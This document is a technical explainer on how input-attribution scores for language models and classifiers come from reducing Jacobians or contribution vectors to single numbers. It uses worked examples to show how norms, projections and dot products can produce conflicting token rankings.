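# How reducing one influence map to single scores produces conflicting attributions

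## What an influence map is and how it becomes one score per input

Input attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input, such as a word or a region of an image, a score for its importance to that output. Developers use these scores to trace errors and, above all, to look for shortcuts, which are cues that a model relies on even though they are irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark or a person's name. However, two methods can give the same word very different scores.

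Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, applied four common methods to one sentence from a collection of film reviews. The model was a version of the language model BERT that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The gradient norm gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest. Integrated gradients put it somewhere in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of tying particular names to a label would probably not know whether these scores supported the suspicion or weakened it. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post about the same work, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show LIME in the middle instead of at the bottom, but the two gradient scores still disagree.

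Some of the methods disagree because they collect different evidence. LIME masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results, while integrated gradients averages derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one. But the gradient norm and gradient times input both start from the same gradient, a vector that describes how the classifier's score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent the word. The gradient norm is the length of that vector, and gradient times input is its dot product with the word's own representation. Switching from the length to the dot product moves "Eastwood" from the top of the list to the bottom, though the gradient is the same.

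An *influence map* is the full record of how each input affects a model's state or output, with a vector or matrix for every input. A *reduction* is the rule that turns each vector or matrix into one score. Many papers call it "aggregation".

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector x_t, called an embedding, for the token at each position t. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 entries. The first layer uses the embeddings to compute a vector called a hidden state for each position, and each later layer computes new hidden states from those of the layer below. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions.

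The model predicts the next token from y, the final hidden state at the last position. It has an unembedding vector w for every token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of w with y is that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A classifier such as the BERT model above ends in much the same way, but it scores labels instead of tokens.

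### Two kinds of influence map

One common influence map describes how y responds to small changes in the input. For each input token, *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines the Jacobian J_t, the matrix of partial derivatives of y with respect to the token's embedding x_t. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in y changes as the j-th number in x_t changes. Adding a small vector δ to x_t shifts y by roughly J_t δ.

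For Llama 3.2 3B, each J_t has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, which is more than nine million numbers for a single token. Computing it in full takes 3,072 backward passes, the procedure software uses to compute derivatives. If we pick a direction v in the space of hidden states beforehand, a single backward pass gives the row vector v^T J_t for every token. Some reductions are probably popular partly because they need so little computation, regardless of what they measure.

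Papers differ in which quantity they differentiate. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) takes derivatives of hidden states in the middle of the model, while *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) takes derivatives of the logits. The logits are W y, where W stacks all the unembedding vectors, so their Jacobian is W J_t, which gives more weight to the directions of y that move many logits.

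The other common map takes the hidden state apart. A contribution vector c_t is the portion of a hidden state that a method credits to input token t. In an exact decomposition the portions add up to the whole:

y = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_T

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) builds such vectors layer by layer for BERT-type models. Each embedding initially belongs entirely to its own token. Attention forms weighted sums, so if we treat the weights as fixed for this input, each portion can be weighted and summed separately. Layer normalisation divides a hidden state by its standard deviation, so the method divides every portion by that same number. The feed-forward part of the layer is harder because its activation function f is curved, and f(a + b) does not generally equal f(a) + f(b). The method replaces the curve with a straight line through the origin that meets the curve at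 the actual input value, and applies that line to every portion. Biases, the constants a network adds whatever the input, belong to no token. DecompX divides them among the tokens, giving more of a bias to a token whose portion is large and lies along the same line as the bias.

Other choices would also have kept the sum exact. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) uses a local linear approximation of the activation function and collects the biases in a separate term. Its portions and that term also add up exactly, but the same token can get a different share. Exactness is useful at the output. In *DePass* (2025), which decomposes the hidden states of large language models in a similar way, the dot products of the portions with w add up to the logit, so each product is a definite part of the score.

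### How the two maps relate

The product J_t x_t is a vector of the right size to serve as c_t, and in a purely linear model without biases, these products add up to y. Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, are not linear, so the products need not add up to y. For example, let the output be a times b, with a = 3 and b = 2. The derivative with respect to a is 2, and multiplying it by a gives 6. The derivative with respect to b is 3, and multiplying it by b also gives 6. The products sum to 12, twice the output. Attention also multiplies two quantities that depend on the input, the weights and the vectors they weight. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) derives the extra term for an attention head and concludes that gradient times input can over- or under-represent some heads.

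Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found the same gap in Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the products of the ordinary Jacobians and the embeddings did not add up to the models' output vectors. Golden then froze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation at their values for this prompt, and differentiated only the rest. With the resulting "detached" Jacobians J_t^+, the sum of all J_t^+ x_t matches the output y with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision.

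So J_t^+ x_t is a contribution vector, and the freezing closely resembles the DecompX rule. For an activation of the form x · gate(x), holding the gate constant gives exactly the line through the origin that DecompX uses.

The detached Jacobian reproduces the computation at one input but does not describe what happens at nearby inputs. In the toy function, freezing a attributes all 6 to b and none to a. Similarly, when a token steers attention towards other tokens but supplies little content itself, a decomposition with frozen attention weights gives it no credit for the steering, whereas J_t includes that effect. There is reason to prefer c_t for describing what the present state consists of, but J_t is the better map for finding what would change it, at least for small changes.

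### Extraction, then aggregation

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper on image classifiers, divides the making of a heatmap into two steps. Extraction produces a vector or matrix for each location in the image, and aggregation reduces each vector or matrix to one number.

Each location has two vectors with one entry per channel (a feature that the layer computes at every location in the image). The vector x holds the activations, and g holds the gradient of the output with respect to them. Extraction can keep g alone, multiply g and x entry by entry, or form the matrix of all products of an entry of g with an entry of x. The rationale is that each option gives the location's share of a training update for an imaginary layer inserted at that point that leaves the activations unchanged.

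The aggregation functions are simple enough to try on the vector (3, −4, 1):

- The norm, the square root of the sum of squares, gives about 5.1. Applied to the matrix of products it yields NormGrad, a method that the authors introduce.
- The sum gives 0, because the positive and negative entries cancel. Rebuffi and colleagues liken it to a vote among channels. Applied to the entrywise product it yields "linear approximation", the image version of gradient times input.
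- A positive filter replaces negative values with zero, and its place in the order matters. Summing first and filtering afterwards gives 0. On the entrywise product this yields Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, in networks that average over the whole image after their convolutional layers. Filtering the entries first and then taking the norm gives about 3.2, and on the entrywise product this yields a variant of NormGrad.
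- The maximum of the absolute values gives 4, which comes from the entry −4. Applied to g alone it yields the early gradient maps for image classifiers.

A method's name thus stands for a pair of choices, but it does not always specify both. Bastings and colleagues use "gradient times input" to mean a dot product, which sums the entries of the entrywise product. Liu and colleagues compare their own scores with a baseline called "Input × Gradient", which takes the norm of the same entrywise product. For a token whose product is (3, −4, 1), the sum gives a score of 0 and the norm gives 5.1, and only the sum can be negative for other tokens.

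The plain gradient has the same problem in text models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes taking a norm as the common way to reduce the gradient to one score, and taking its dot product with the embedding as a step from measuring sensitivity to measuring importance. Other researchers average the gradient's entries, which did badly when Bastings and colleagues planted known causes in their training data.

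### Four reductions of a Jacobian

A Jacobian maps a small change in the embedding to the resulting change in the hidden state y. Reducing it to a single score requires one choice about the input and one about the output. For the input, the score can allow for any small change to the embedding or use the actual embedding x_t. For the output, it can count movement of y in every direction or only along a chosen direction v.

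| | Input side open | Input side fixed to x_t |
|---|---|---|
| **Output side open** | ‖J_t‖_F, the Frobenius norm | ‖J_t x_t‖, a norm |
| **Output side fixed to v** | ‖v^T J_t‖, a norm | v^T J_t x_t, a signed number |

The Frobenius norm ‖J_t‖_F is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. It is proportional to the typical (root-mean-square) shift in y when the embedding moves a small fixed distance in a random direction. Maiorca and colleagues compute this norm for their logit Jacobians, sum it over output positions, and divide by the total so that the scores of all tokens sum to one.

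To the right in the top row, ‖J_t x_t‖ uses the actual embedding instead of the random nudge. The counterpart for an exact decomposition is ‖c_t‖, which Modarressi and colleagues describe as a measure of a token's total attribution.

For the bottom row, Liu and colleagues prove that ‖v^T J_t‖ is the largest movement along v that a nudge of fixed small length can cause. If v is the unembedding vector of some token, this is the length of the gradient of that token's logit. The last cell, v^T J_t x_t, is then gradient times input, taken as a dot product, and it is the only one of the four that distinguishes a push towards the output from a push away from it. Its counterpart for contribution vectors is w · c_t, which adds up to the logit in *DePass*.

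"Eastwood" is in the bottom row. When v is the direction in which the classifier's sentiment score rises fastest, the word ranks first in the left-hand cell and last in the right-hand cell.

Contribution vectors have counterparts only in the right-hand column because c_t already includes the actual embedding. No later reduction can remove that embedding to measure how the model would respond to a different one.

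Maiorca and colleagues provide some evidence on how closely the two cells of the top row agree. They compared their Frobenius scores with an attention statistic. For a single layer with fixed attention weights, this statistic amounts to the norm along the actual embedding, summed over attention heads. Across 85 documents and the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the two orderings of tokens had an average rank correlation of 0.635, where 1 is perfect agreement. They argue that the two should agree when the heads do not systematically cancel one another and the embedding is an unremarkable direction of roughly constant length. But attention covers only part of what the Jacobian records, so some of the shortfall from 1 comes from the difference in maps and some from the difference in reductions, and the two effects cannot be separated using this correlation.

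### Comparing rankings and testing them

Scores from different cells are on different scales, so researchers usually compare the input rankings instead. Practitioners seem to do the same. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 24 thought that importance values from different methods were not directly comparable.

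Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares two complete orderings. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the share of the k highest-ranked inputs that two rankings have in common. The two measures can differ widely. If two rankings of five tokens are the same except that the first and second places are swapped, their rank correlation is 0.9 but their top-1 overlap is zero. A developer who looks only at the top token will see a different one in each ranking.

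Comparing signed scores also requires deciding whether to take their absolute values first, which is itself a small reduction. Krishna and colleagues pick the top k by magnitude, so a token that pushes strongly against the output counts as a top token, whereas Bastings and colleagues keep the sign, which puts such a token at the bottom.

Two rankings can agree and both be wrong. The usual way to check a ranking against the model itself is the deletion test, which removes the top-ranked inputs and measures how far the output score falls. Removing the inputs the model relied on most should lower the score most. The results are summarized by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which *Normalized AOPC* (2024) defines as the average change in the output over all removal steps. Liu and colleagues remove the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens and measure the change in the log-probability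 of the correct next token.

Removing a token means putting a filler in its place, and the choice of filler can greatly affect the scores. On LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on distant context, Liu and colleagues first used zero vectors as the filler. For the model Gemma-3 1B, their Input × Gradient baseline then scored −1.56 and integrated gradients −0.69, where a more negative number is better. With padding tokens as the filler, the two methods scored nearly the same, at −0.80 and −0.81. Text with fillers in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so part of any drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the removed words.

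The order of removal also matters. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score drops when the top-ranked inputs are removed, and a large drop is better, while sufficiency measures the drop when only those inputs are kept, and a small drop is better. Suppose a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a positive label. An explanation that names only "wonderful" does perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because "superb" keeps the score high after "wonderful" is removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

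All these versions of the deletion test track the score of one output. They suit scores from the bottom row of the table, provided v is the direction for that output. A score from the top row estimates how much a token moves the hidden state as a whole, and that estimate may be correct even when the score does badly in a deletion test.

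## Why the same map can produce different rankings

A prompt of three tokens and a hidden state with two entries are enough to make the reductions disagree. Suppose a decomposition credits tokens A, B and C with the contribution vectors

A = (−3, 4), B = (4, 1), C = (3, 3)

which add up to the hidden state y = (4, 8). Suppose also that the model is about to write a token, the target, with the unembedding vector w = (1, 0), and that it might have written an alternative with the unembedding vector w' = (0.9, −0.4). The target's logit is w · y = 4 and the alternative's is 0.4, so the target leads by 3.6.

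| | Norm | Projection onto the direction of y | Contribution to the target's logit | Contribution to the target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 2.24 | −3 | 1.3 |
| B | 4.12 | 2.68 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C | 4.24 | 4.02 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum of scores | 13.37 | 8.94 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Quantity to explain | 8.94 (length of y) | 8.94 (length of y) | 4 | 3.6 |
| Ranking | A, C, B | C, B, A | B, C, A | C, A, B |

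All four columns come from the same three vectors, but no two columns give the same order. The norm ranking is the exact reverse of the ranking by effect on the target's logit. Anyone who read the norm column as a list of reasons for the target would put the only token that lowered the target's logit at the top.

The last column looks odd, because A lowers the target's logit and still helps the target against the alternative. A takes 3 off the target's logit but 4.3 off the alternative's, so it widens the lead by 1.3. B adds 4 to the target's logit, but most of that is no help against the alternative, whose logit B raises by 3.2. If we subtract A from y, the target's logit goes up from 4 to 7 while its lead falls from 3.6 to 2.3. (Removing the token from a real prompt would also change B and C, because the attention weights would shift.)

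### Which scores add up

The scores in each of the three signed columns add up to the quantity they explain, because v · A + v · B + v · C = v · (A + B + C) for any direction v. Each score is therefore a share of that quantity, even if some shares are negative.

The norms add up to 13.37, about 1.5 times the length of y. A and B partly cancel when added, since their first entries are −3 and 4, but their norms include both entries in full. Norms add up to the length of the sum only when all the vectors point the same way. Norms also don't depend on the output. Modarressi and colleagues object that changing a model's classification head, which turns the final hidden state into label scores, would not affect norm-based scores. In the example, replacing w with any other vector would leave the first column unchanged.

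Dividing the second column by the length of y gives shares of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, which add up to 1. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, use this measure to compare parts of a network, such as its attention and feed-forward layers, but the algebra is the same for tokens. They wanted a score that depends on both a vector's relative size and its direction. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, report size and direction separately, as the ratio of the norms and the cosine of the angle with y. Token A has a ratio of 0.56 and a cosine of 0.45, and token C has a ratio of 0.47 and a cosine of 0.95. Multiplying each pair gives back the shares, 0.25 and 0.45. Two numbers preserve more of the vector than one, but someone must decide how to combine them before they give a ranking.

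### The same problem with gradients

Rankings based on gradients can conflict just as badly. Suppose tokens P and Q both have the embedding (1, 1), and the gradient of the output score is (3, −3) for P and (1, 1) for Q. P ranks first by gradient norm (about 4.2 versus 1.4), but Q ranks first by the dot product of gradient and embedding (2 versus 0).

| Reduction | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient | 4.24 | 1.41 |
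| Largest absolute entry of the gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Norm of the gradient times norm of the embedding | 6 | 2 |
| Mean absolute entry of gradient times input | 3 | 1 |
| Dot product of gradient and embedding | 0 | 2 |

Four of the five reductions rank P first, but the dot product ranks Q first. Adding 0.1 to the first entry of P's embedding and subtracting 0.1 from the second raises the score by about 0.6. Making the embedding 10 per cent longer adds 0.1 to both entries, and the two effects cancel. For Q, the same lengthening raises the score by about 0.2, while raising the first entry and lowering the second by the same amount has no effect. The norm measures the effect of the most effective small change in any direction, whereas the dot product measures only the effect of changing the embedding's length.

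The third row is the basic form of NormGrad, an image method from Rebuffi and colleagues. They note that its heatmaps are less specific to one class than those of other methods, because it highlights locations with large contributions, whether positive or negative. The fourth row shows that a small difference in a formula can change the scores. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) describes one of its baselines as the mean of gradient times input, but the formula it gives takes the absolute value of each entry before averaging. Without the absolute values, P would score 0 and Q would score 1. Bastings and colleagues concluded from their tests that the way a gradient vector is reduced to a single number "can matter a lot".

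Signed scores from gradients, unlike those from contribution vectors, need not add up to the output. Besides the attention term described earlier, *XAI for Transformers* identifies layer normalisation as a cause, since doubling the layer's input leaves its output almost unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over the whole input, measures the effect of such scaling, so the sum is almost zero. The paper gives the ratio of the summed scores going into the layer to those coming out as 1 − Var/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, this ratio is about one hundred-thousandth. In one of the paper's experiments, on a transformer that recognises handwritten digits, the summed scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output.

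### When reductions agree

The dot product of a direction v with a contribution c is

v · c = ‖v‖ ‖c‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The length of v is the same for every token. If every contribution also makes the same acute angle with v, then cos θ is the same positive number throughout, each projection is the norm times a constant, and the two rankings are identical. If the shared angle is obtuse, the constant is negative and the ranking is reversed, unless we take absolute values first.

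The rankings can agree even when the angles differ. When two contributions both make acute angles with v, the longer one still ranks higher unless the shorter one's cosine is larger by a factor greater than the ratio of their lengths. In the example, A is 1.18 times as long as C, but C's cosine with y is 2.12 times A's, so C ranks above A.

Projection onto y also ranks tokens exactly as the norm does if the contributions are at right angles to one another. Since y is the sum of the contributions, the dot product of c with y equals ‖c‖² plus the dot products of c with all the other contributions. When the contributions are at right angles, those extra terms are zero and the projection is ‖c‖²/‖y‖. In the example, the extra terms are large. B and C point in similar directions and have a dot product of 15, which raises both their projections, while A and B have a dot product of −8.

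Ferrando and colleagues measured how such vectors spread out, using 500 samples from a collection of film reviews. They compared the vectors that tokens contribute within a single attention block with the block's outputs. The outputs mostly point in similar directions, with average cosines close to 1. The contributions are much more scattered, and their average cosine is near zero in the first layers. The researchers give this as a reason to take direction into account instead of relying on the norm. This seems a good reason for a direction such as w, because scattered vectors are unlikely to make equal angles with a direction unrelated to how they spread. It is a weaker reason for y, because the norm and the projection would agree if the contributions were at right angles to one another. However, an average near zero does not establish that they are, since positive and negative cosines could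 cancel.

Equal angles are not enough to make the gradient norm and gradient times input agree unless the embeddings also have equal lengths. The dot product g · x equals ‖g‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, and here the embedding x differs from token to token. P and Q have embeddings of equal length, but the angle between gradient and embedding is 90 degrees for P and 0 degrees for Q.

### The norm as an upper bound

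A cosine is never larger than 1, so a direction v of length one always satisfies

|v · c| ≤ ‖c‖

with equality when v points along c or directly away from it. The norm is thus the largest effect that a contribution has along any direction of length one. The result of Liu and colleagues about ‖vᵀJ_t‖ rests on the same inequality, except that they fix v and let the change in the embedding vary.

Each token has its largest effect along a different direction, A along (−0.6, 0.8) and C along (0.71, 0.71). A norm ranking therefore compares A's effect on one quantity with C's effect on another. This is a reasonable way to find which token could have the largest effect on some output, but a poor way to compare their effects on a particular output.

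The bound is more useful for small norms than for large ones. A contribution of length 0.1 cannot change any logit by more than 0.1 times the length of that output's unembedding vector, so we can rule out the token as a major direct contributor to any output. A large norm does not guarantee a large effect on a given output. In the example, the difference w − w' has length 0.41, so A can change the target's lead by up to 2.06 and C by up to 1.75. The actual changes are 1.3 for A and 1.5 for C, which reverses their order.

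A token with a contribution of zero ranks last, or ties for last, when tokens are ranked by norm. In a signed ranking, it ranks above every token with a negative contribution. A low rank therefore means a small contribution when ranking by norm, but can mean a large negative one in a signed ranking.

### Any ranking is reachable

In the three-token example, the directions y, w and w − w' give three different orders, and their opposites give the reverse of each. These are all six possible orders of three tokens, so every ranking of A, B and C comes from some direction. The direction −w, for example, gives the ranking by norm.

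The same holds for longer prompts whenever the contributions c_1, …, c_n are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. *Sorting from Counterexamples* (Alon, Moran and Moran, 2026) uses the simplest case, in which each item's vector lies along its own axis. The score of item i is then the i-th entry of v, so we can produce any ranking by choosing v.

In general, we can choose any scores s = (s_1, …, s_n), such as n for the token that should come first, n − 1 for the next and so on. Let M be the matrix whose rows are the contributions. We need a direction v with Mv = s.

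1. Look for a v of the form Mᵀa, which turns the equation into MMᵀa = s.
2. This has a solution if the square matrix MMᵀ is invertible, so suppose that MMᵀa = 0 for some a. Multiplying by aᵀ gives ‖Mᵀa‖² = 0, and hence a_1c_1 + … + a_nc_n = 0.
3. The contributions are linearly independent, so every entry of a must be zero. MMᵀ is therefore invertible, and v = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹s gives exactly the chosen scores.

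A set of n vectors can be linearly independent only if each vector has at least n entries. Hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B have 3,072 entries, so if a prompt has at most 3,072 tokens and their contributions are linearly independent, every possible ranking of the tokens has a direction that produces it.

Producing every possible ranking takes one fewer dimension than producing every possible set of scores, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the order. This is why three tokens could take all six orders in a plane. In *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, Cover (1967) asked how many rankings of n paintings a judge can produce by weighting d numerical attributes. The judge can produce all n! rankings when d is at least n − 1, provided the points representing the paintings are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane and so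 on).

With more items, the share of possible orders falls quickly. Cover shows that this share equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails in n − 2 coin flips, where the coins come up heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4, and so on down to 1/n. Four points in a plane allow 12 of the 24 orders, and five allow 20 of 120. For d = 3,072, the formula gives a share of 100% at 3,073 tokens and less than one in a million at 3,100. But the total number of orders for 3,100 tokens has more than 9,000 digits, so even that small share is an enormous number of orders. Some tokens may never be able to come first. For example, if one point lies inside the triangle formed by three others, no direction in the plane ranks it first or last.

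It is also harder to produce a ranking with a clear margin than to produce the ranking alone. The contributions (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) are linearly independent, so either can come first, but along a direction of length one their scores never differ by more than 0.01. A related limit applies to search engines that rank documents by a dot product with a query vector. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) suppose that all vectors have length one and that, for every set of k documents out of n, some query must score the set above the rest by at least 2γ. Two different sets then need query vectors at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such vectors. With a gap of 0.2 (γ = 0.1), allowing every set of 1,000 documents out of 10,000 to rank first takes at least 1,354 dimensions.

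In practice, the number of dimensions needed seems to be much higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors freely to fit the task, pairs out of 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions, although the theorem requires only 4. A model's contribution vectors vary in length, and nobody adjusts them to make every ranking possible, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Still, many of the rankings that the proof allows probably depend on tiny differences between scores.

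Still, not every ranking is equally meaningful. The proof starts from a ranking and works back to a direction, but anyone trying to learn about the model needs to start from the direction. Liu and colleagues write that "any choice of projection vector v defines a new explanandum" (a new thing to explain). A ranking from an arbitrary v correctly describes movement along v, but it is useful only if v corresponds to an output or property that someone asked about.

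Requiring v to come from the question removes nearly all the freedom to choose a ranking. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about ten billion ordered pairs of a target and an alternative, while the tokens of a 20-token prompt can be ranked in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Comparisons between two outputs can therefore justify at most about one ranking in 240 million.

Ten billion directions still give an analyst many ways to get a preferred ranking. In the three-token example, B ranks first for the target's logit alone, and C ranks first for the target's lead over the alternative w'. Against another alternative, with the unembedding vector (1, −1), A, B and C contribute 4, 1 and 3 to the target's lead, so A ranks first. An analyst who wants to blame a particular token could try alternatives until that token ranks first, so analysts should choose the output and the alternative before computing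 the scores.

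## Scores based on norms

A norm-based score measures the size of an input's influence and ignores its direction. The norm of a Jacobian or gradient estimates how much a slight change to an input could affect the model. The norm of a contribution vector measures how much the input added to the model's state.

Four norms are in common use. For a vector c with d entries and a matrix J:

- The L1 norm, |c_1| + … + |c_d|, counts every entry in proportion to its size, so it favours influence that is spread over many entries.
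- The L2 norm, √(c_1² + … + c_d²), is the ordinary length. Squaring gives large entries extra weight.
- The maximum absolute value looks only at the largest entry and ignores the rest.
- The Frobenius norm, ‖J‖_F, is the L2 norm applied to a matrix. It can rank an input with many moderate effects above an input with one strong effect.

The choice can change the ranking by itself. Each norm below puts a different vector first.

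| | L1 | L2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = (10, 10, 10, 10) | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| V = (20, 10, 0, 0) | 30 | 22.4 | 20 |
| W = (21, 0, 0, 0) | 21 | 21 | 21 |

L1 and the maximum also depend on the coordinate system. If we rotate the axes so that U becomes (20, 0, 0, 0), its L1 norm falls from 40 to 20 and its maximum rises from 10 to 20, but its L2 norm stays at 20. This is a reason to prefer L2 when the individual coordinates have no special meaning.

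The main advantage of ‖J_t‖_F and ‖c_t‖ is that they need no target output, so they can be used on hidden states in the middle of a model, or by someone who doesn't yet know which output to ask about. (The norm of a gradient does need a target, because someone has to choose the score to differentiate.) Norms also keep opposing effects from cancelling as they do in a sum. A developer looking for anything unusual would probably want to see an input that strongly raises one feature and lowers another. Gradient norms do well at finding shortcuts that researchers plant in training data.

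The size of an effect may also carry over between models better than its direction. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines when an open language model can help explain a closed one, compares how different models respond to changes in the input. The responses agree in magnitude but not in direction. An open model might therefore help identify which parts of a prompt influence a closed model's output, without showing the direction of that influence.

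Scores based on norms don't cancel when researchers add them up, so longer sources tend to score higher. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a baseline that takes the L1 norm of each token's gradient and sums these norms over a whole source, such as a sentence. Since norms are never negative, an extra token can raise the total but never lower it.

### From attention weights to norms

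Many researchers used to read attention weights as importance scores. However, the output of an attention head at position i is a weighted sum of vectors:

Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed scoring token j by ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ instead of by its attention weight α_ij alone, where f(x_j) is the vector that the head computes from the token. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 then scores 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 8 scores 0.8.

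In BERT, on 992 passages from Wikipedia, punctuation and the special token that separates two passages had large attention weights but generally small contributions. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the two factors tended to offset each other. For ordinary tokens it was only −0.06. This helps explain an earlier finding that changing the attention to separators hardly affected BERT's predictions. When no token has useful information for a head, the head can put its weight on a token with a short vector, which adds little to its output.

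BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words in this way. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, so rarer words tended to have longer vectors. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the score on a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. When they aligned the English word that was the model's input at that step, using norms instead of weights cut the error rate in the best layer from 29.8 to 25.0 per cent. The error rate was 83.0 per cent when they used the same layer, which also had the largest norms, to align the English word the model was about to generate.

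A single head is only a small part of a layer. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, extended the score to nearly all of it:

1. Sum the vectors α_ij f(x_j) over all heads.
2. Add the residual connection, which carries a token's own vector past the attention step.
3. Pass each token's portion through both of the layer's normalisations, which also multiply every entry by a learned weight.
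4. Take the L2 norm of the result.

The method accounts for the feed-forward network only through the standard deviation in the second normalisation. It then combines the layers by rollout, which multiplies their score matrices, to get one score per input token.

The researchers compared the resulting rankings with those from gradient times input in versions of BERT trained for three classification tasks. The table gives the average rank correlations.

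| What the score includes | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding only the first normalisation destroys the agreement. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few of the first normalisation's learned weights are outliers, and that the second has opposite outliers in the same places. They suspect that these outliers partly cancel. Without the second normalisation, a few inflated entries can dominate an L2 norm.

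These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the score used for comparison was itself the L2 norm of gradient times input. They show that two unsigned scores rank tokens similarly, but both scores could still miss what the prediction depended on. The contribution norms were, however, much faster to compute than norms based on full layer-by-layer Jacobians. For 256 film-review sentences, the Jacobian-based norms took about two hours, while all the attention and contribution scores together took five seconds.

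### Distance to the output instead of length

Ferrando and colleagues gave a second reason to distrust the L2 norm of a contribution, besides the scattered directions described earlier. A few coordinates of a transformer's vectors have disproportionately large values, and squaring makes them dominate the score.

Their method, ALTI, measures how close each contribution is to the block's output y, using the L1 distance:

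d_j = ‖y − c_j‖₁

score_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_j), divided by the sum of this quantity over all tokens

In the earlier example with A = (−3, 4), B = (4, 1), C = (3, 3) and y = (4, 8), the L1 norm of y is 12, and the L1 distances from A, B and C to y are 11, 7 and 6. Subtracting these from 12 leaves 1, 5 and 6, so the scores are 0.08, 0.42 and 0.50. Token A, which had the largest L2 norm, now has the lowest score.

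ALTI's score is a sum over coordinates. An entry of c_j that lies between zero and the matching entry of y adds its absolute value to the score, and an entry with the opposite sign subtracts it, so A gets 4 − 3 = 1. As long as no entry overshoots y, ALTI is closer to a projection than to a norm, because entries that disagree in sign with y lower the score.

Oddly, a contribution of 2y scores zero under ALTI. It points in exactly the same direction as the output y, but it overshoots, and it scores zero because its distance from y is ‖y‖₁. Other tokens must have cancelled half of this contribution, but the score doesn't count the half that remained.

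Distance still did better than length in experiments by Ferrando and colleagues, who used the L2 norm in both versions to isolate the effect of this change. For BERT on film reviews, switching from length to distance raised comprehensiveness from 0.134 to 0.30 (higher is better) and lowered sufficiency from 0.18 to 0.045 (lower is better). Distance did better on both measures in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets.

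Switching from L2 to L1 distance made less difference, raising comprehensiveness for BERT on film reviews from 0.30 to 0.317. L1 also beat L2 for reducing gradient times input to a single score in all six reported settings, but never by more than 0.016. In these tests, whether a score took account of direction mattered much more than which norm it used.

GlobEnc had mixed results in the same tests. On short film reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.174, below the 0.199 of the gradient-times-input norm, the standard it had been judged against. On longer Yelp reviews, GlobEnc did better than the norm, scoring 0.118 against 0.081.

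ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the model, so it gives a token the same score whichever label is being explained. It still does well on tests that track the probability of one label, probably because the final state of a model trained to classify reviews contains little besides the label, so a push towards that state is also a push towards the label. The final state of a general language model has to support thousands of possible next tokens, so ALTI's advantage may be smaller there.

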